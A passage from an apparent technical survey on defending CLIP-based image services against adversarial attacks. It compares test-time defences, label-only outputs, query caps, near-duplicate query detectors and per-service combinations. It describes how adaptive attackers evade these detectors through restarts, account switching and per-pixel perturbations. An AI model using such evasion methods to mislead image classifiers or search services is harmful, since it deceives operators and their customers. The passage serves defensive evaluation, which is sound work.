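The newest method leads slightly on ImageNet but is far behind R-TPT on CIFAR-100, so an operator can't choose a defence from a single benchmark. R-TPT suits labelling better than search because a search service embeds its gallery before anyone types a query, so it has no list of label texts to adjust for each image.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

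The attacker in these tests has all the encoder's parameters but doesn't know that the service uses a defence. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which proposes another defence for CLIP, describes this as the established setting in the field and uses it too.

Such a test can overstate how well a defence works. Suppose $D$ is the defence, $F$ the classifier and $y$ the correct label. An attacker who doesn't know about $D$ computes one perturbation, $\delta^*$, that misleads $F$ alone. An attacker who knows about $D$ can choose any perturbation within the budget:

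$$
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[F(D(x+\delta))=y\big]\ \le\ \mathbf{1}\big[F(D(x+\delta^*))=y\big]
$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The left side can't be larger than the right, because the informed attacker could also choose $\delta^*$. The JPEG experiment shows how large the difference can be. With the same defence in place, attacks on ImageBind succeeded 5% of the time in one test and 88% in the other.

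Xing and colleagues acknowledge that informed attackers can get around test-time defences. Their own counterattack starts only when $\tau$ is below 0.2, so a perturbation that misleads the encoder without making the image unusually stable would not trigger it. Random processing also gives incomplete protection, because an attacker can average over many random versions of it while computing the perturbation.

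Someone attacking a commercial service may not know which defence it uses, and a transfer attacker doesn't have the encoder's parameters either. The published figures could therefore understate how well the defences work against some real attacks. But an operator can't rely on secrecy, because most of these defences are public and an attacker can add the most likely ones to the surrogates with little effort, as Zhang and colleagues did with compression.

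### Answers that reveal less

The operator can also hinder query attacks by making the service's answers less useful to the attacker. If the service returns only a label, without scores, a targeted attack needs many more queries, and may need thousands. This hinders untargeted attacks much less. DPAttack removed the correct label from the output of commercial services with about 20 queries and no scores. An embedding API can't hide its embeddings, and a search engine can't hide its ranking, because customers pay for them.

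Caps and prices affect honest customers too. The attack on Titan took about 21,000 queries for a successful image, so it would take three weeks under a cap of 1,000 a day. Under the same cap, a shop would need almost three years to embed a gallery of a million photographs. The shop would pay $2,500 at Google's price of $0.0025 per image, compared with $60 at Amazon's. An attacker can get around a cap by opening several accounts, and can often save queries by starting from the result of a transfer attack. Caps are therefore better suited to services whose ordinary users send few images, such as search by image, than to embedding APIs.

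### Detecting near-duplicate queries

A query attack usually sends hundreds or thousands of versions of the same picture, and a service that remembers earlier queries can look for them. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested three recent detectors:

- AdvQDet embeds every query with a CLIP encoder fine-tuned to give near-duplicates similar embeddings. If a new image is too close to an old one, the service repeats its old answer, so the attacker learns nothing about the latest change.
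- QPA links similar queries into networks and looks for networks with a suspicious structure.
- GWAD ignores what the images show and examines how each differs from the one before, because attack algorithms change an image in characteristic ways.

AdvQDet typically detects an attack by the third query. Storing 100 queries for each of a million users takes only about 95 GB, but the service has to search these records every time an image arrives.

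False alarms could be a bigger obstacle. On photographs of traffic signs, Ali and colleagues counted how often AdvQDet mistook an image for a near-duplicate of one from a different class. With a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, this happened for 0.5% of stop signs but 73% of signs for a speed limit of 80. When it does happen, the user gets the answer for the other sign. Online shops might have the same problem, because many of their pictures are nearly identical, such as those of boxes of different sizes against the same white background.

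Adaptive attackers make successive queries look unrelated to the detector while learning from the answers. They can also wait until the service clears its records, or switch accounts, and start again. The developers of all three detectors had reported that a well-known adaptive attack never succeeded. Ali and colleagues designed a new one that, after repeated restarts, succeeded against AdvQDet on about two in five images within the original perturbation budget. Larger budgets raised the rate further. Randomly cropping and resizing each query strengthened the detector, lowering the attack's success rate by up to 26.5 percentage points.

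Two of the detectors failed against an existing attack, Square Attack. QPA's developers had tested it mostly with perturbations limited by their L2 norm, and the L2 version of Square Attack succeeded against it only 1% of the time. When Ali and colleagues limited the change to each pixel instead, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time. Against GWAD, which they tested on CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded more than 99% of the time within the same budget. Ali and colleagues recommend that every evaluation cover this type of perturbation, false alarms, restarts, several realistic budgets and an attack designed for the detector being tested.

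None of these measures affects a pure transfer attack, because the first image the service receives is the finished one and there are no earlier versions to compare it with. Ali and colleagues saw this on a small scale when the standard Square Attack beat AdvQDet on 4.5% of images, each time with its first query. A universal perturbation doesn't create near-duplicates either, because the attacker can add it to photographs of different things. Hiding scores, raising prices and capping queries also fail, because the attacker isn't using the service's answers.

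### Hiding the labels

UnivIntruder needs a list of the victim's labels, but it works almost as well when the labels are reworded or extra ones are added. In Xu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-trained ResNets, its success rate was 77.6% with the true list, 74.5% with reworded labels and 77.3% with extra labels. On one family of CIFAR-10 classifiers, either change raised its success rate from 93.0% to more than 95%.

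Rewording the labels does little to hinder an attacker because CLIP's text encoder gives phrases with similar meanings similar embeddings. To mislead the attacker, the operator would have to publish labels that mean something else, which would also mislead customers. A service that lets customers supply their own labels has no list to hide. Keeping labels secret may help more in a specialised internal system whose categories an outsider couldn't guess.

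### Combinations for the four kinds of service

Nobody seems to have tested a full set of these defences on a working service, so any recommendation has to rely on tests of individual defences.

The provider of an embedding API has the fewest options. It has to return full embeddings, the most informative output an attacker can get from a query, and switching to a robust encoder would make customers' stored vectors incomparable with new ones. The provider can monitor for near-duplicate queries and offer a robust encoder as a separate product. Protection against transfer attacks falls mostly to the customers, who can crop or compress images before sending them and know how much of this their application can tolerate.

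A labelling service can return labels without scores, watch for near-duplicates and process every image before classifying it. If it filters banned products, it only has to detect that something is wrong and ask a person to look. It doesn't have to recover the correct label, which the purifiers mostly failed to do. It can run an ordinary and a robust encoder side by side and send an image for review when they disagree. With the accuracies Xing and colleagues measured for CLIP and FARE, the two would disagree on at least one ordinary image in ten, so this makes sense only for a filter with a few broad categories or for high-risk products. Patches and written words need separate checks, such as blurring text where the service doesn't need to read it.

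In text-to-image search, the operator can process each uploaded image once, before anyone searches for it, so slow methods such as diffusion purifiers are more practical than in a service that must answer at once. The operator can also use query-bank normalisation to correct for hubs, which are images that match too many queries, though it does little against hubs for a single topic. Ranking images with a second, unrelated encoder might help with those, since hubs rarely transferred between unrelated encoders. At least one of the two encoders should be private, because an attacker who has both can compute a perturbation that works on both.

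In search by image, the altered picture may be the query, so the defence has to be fast. Averaging the embeddings of several crops is a reasonable start, since combining crops and flips did not reduce accuracy in the classification tests. A cap on queries would inconvenience few people, but a near-duplicate detector needs care because it could flag ordinary users, who often crop a photograph and search again when they don't like the first results.
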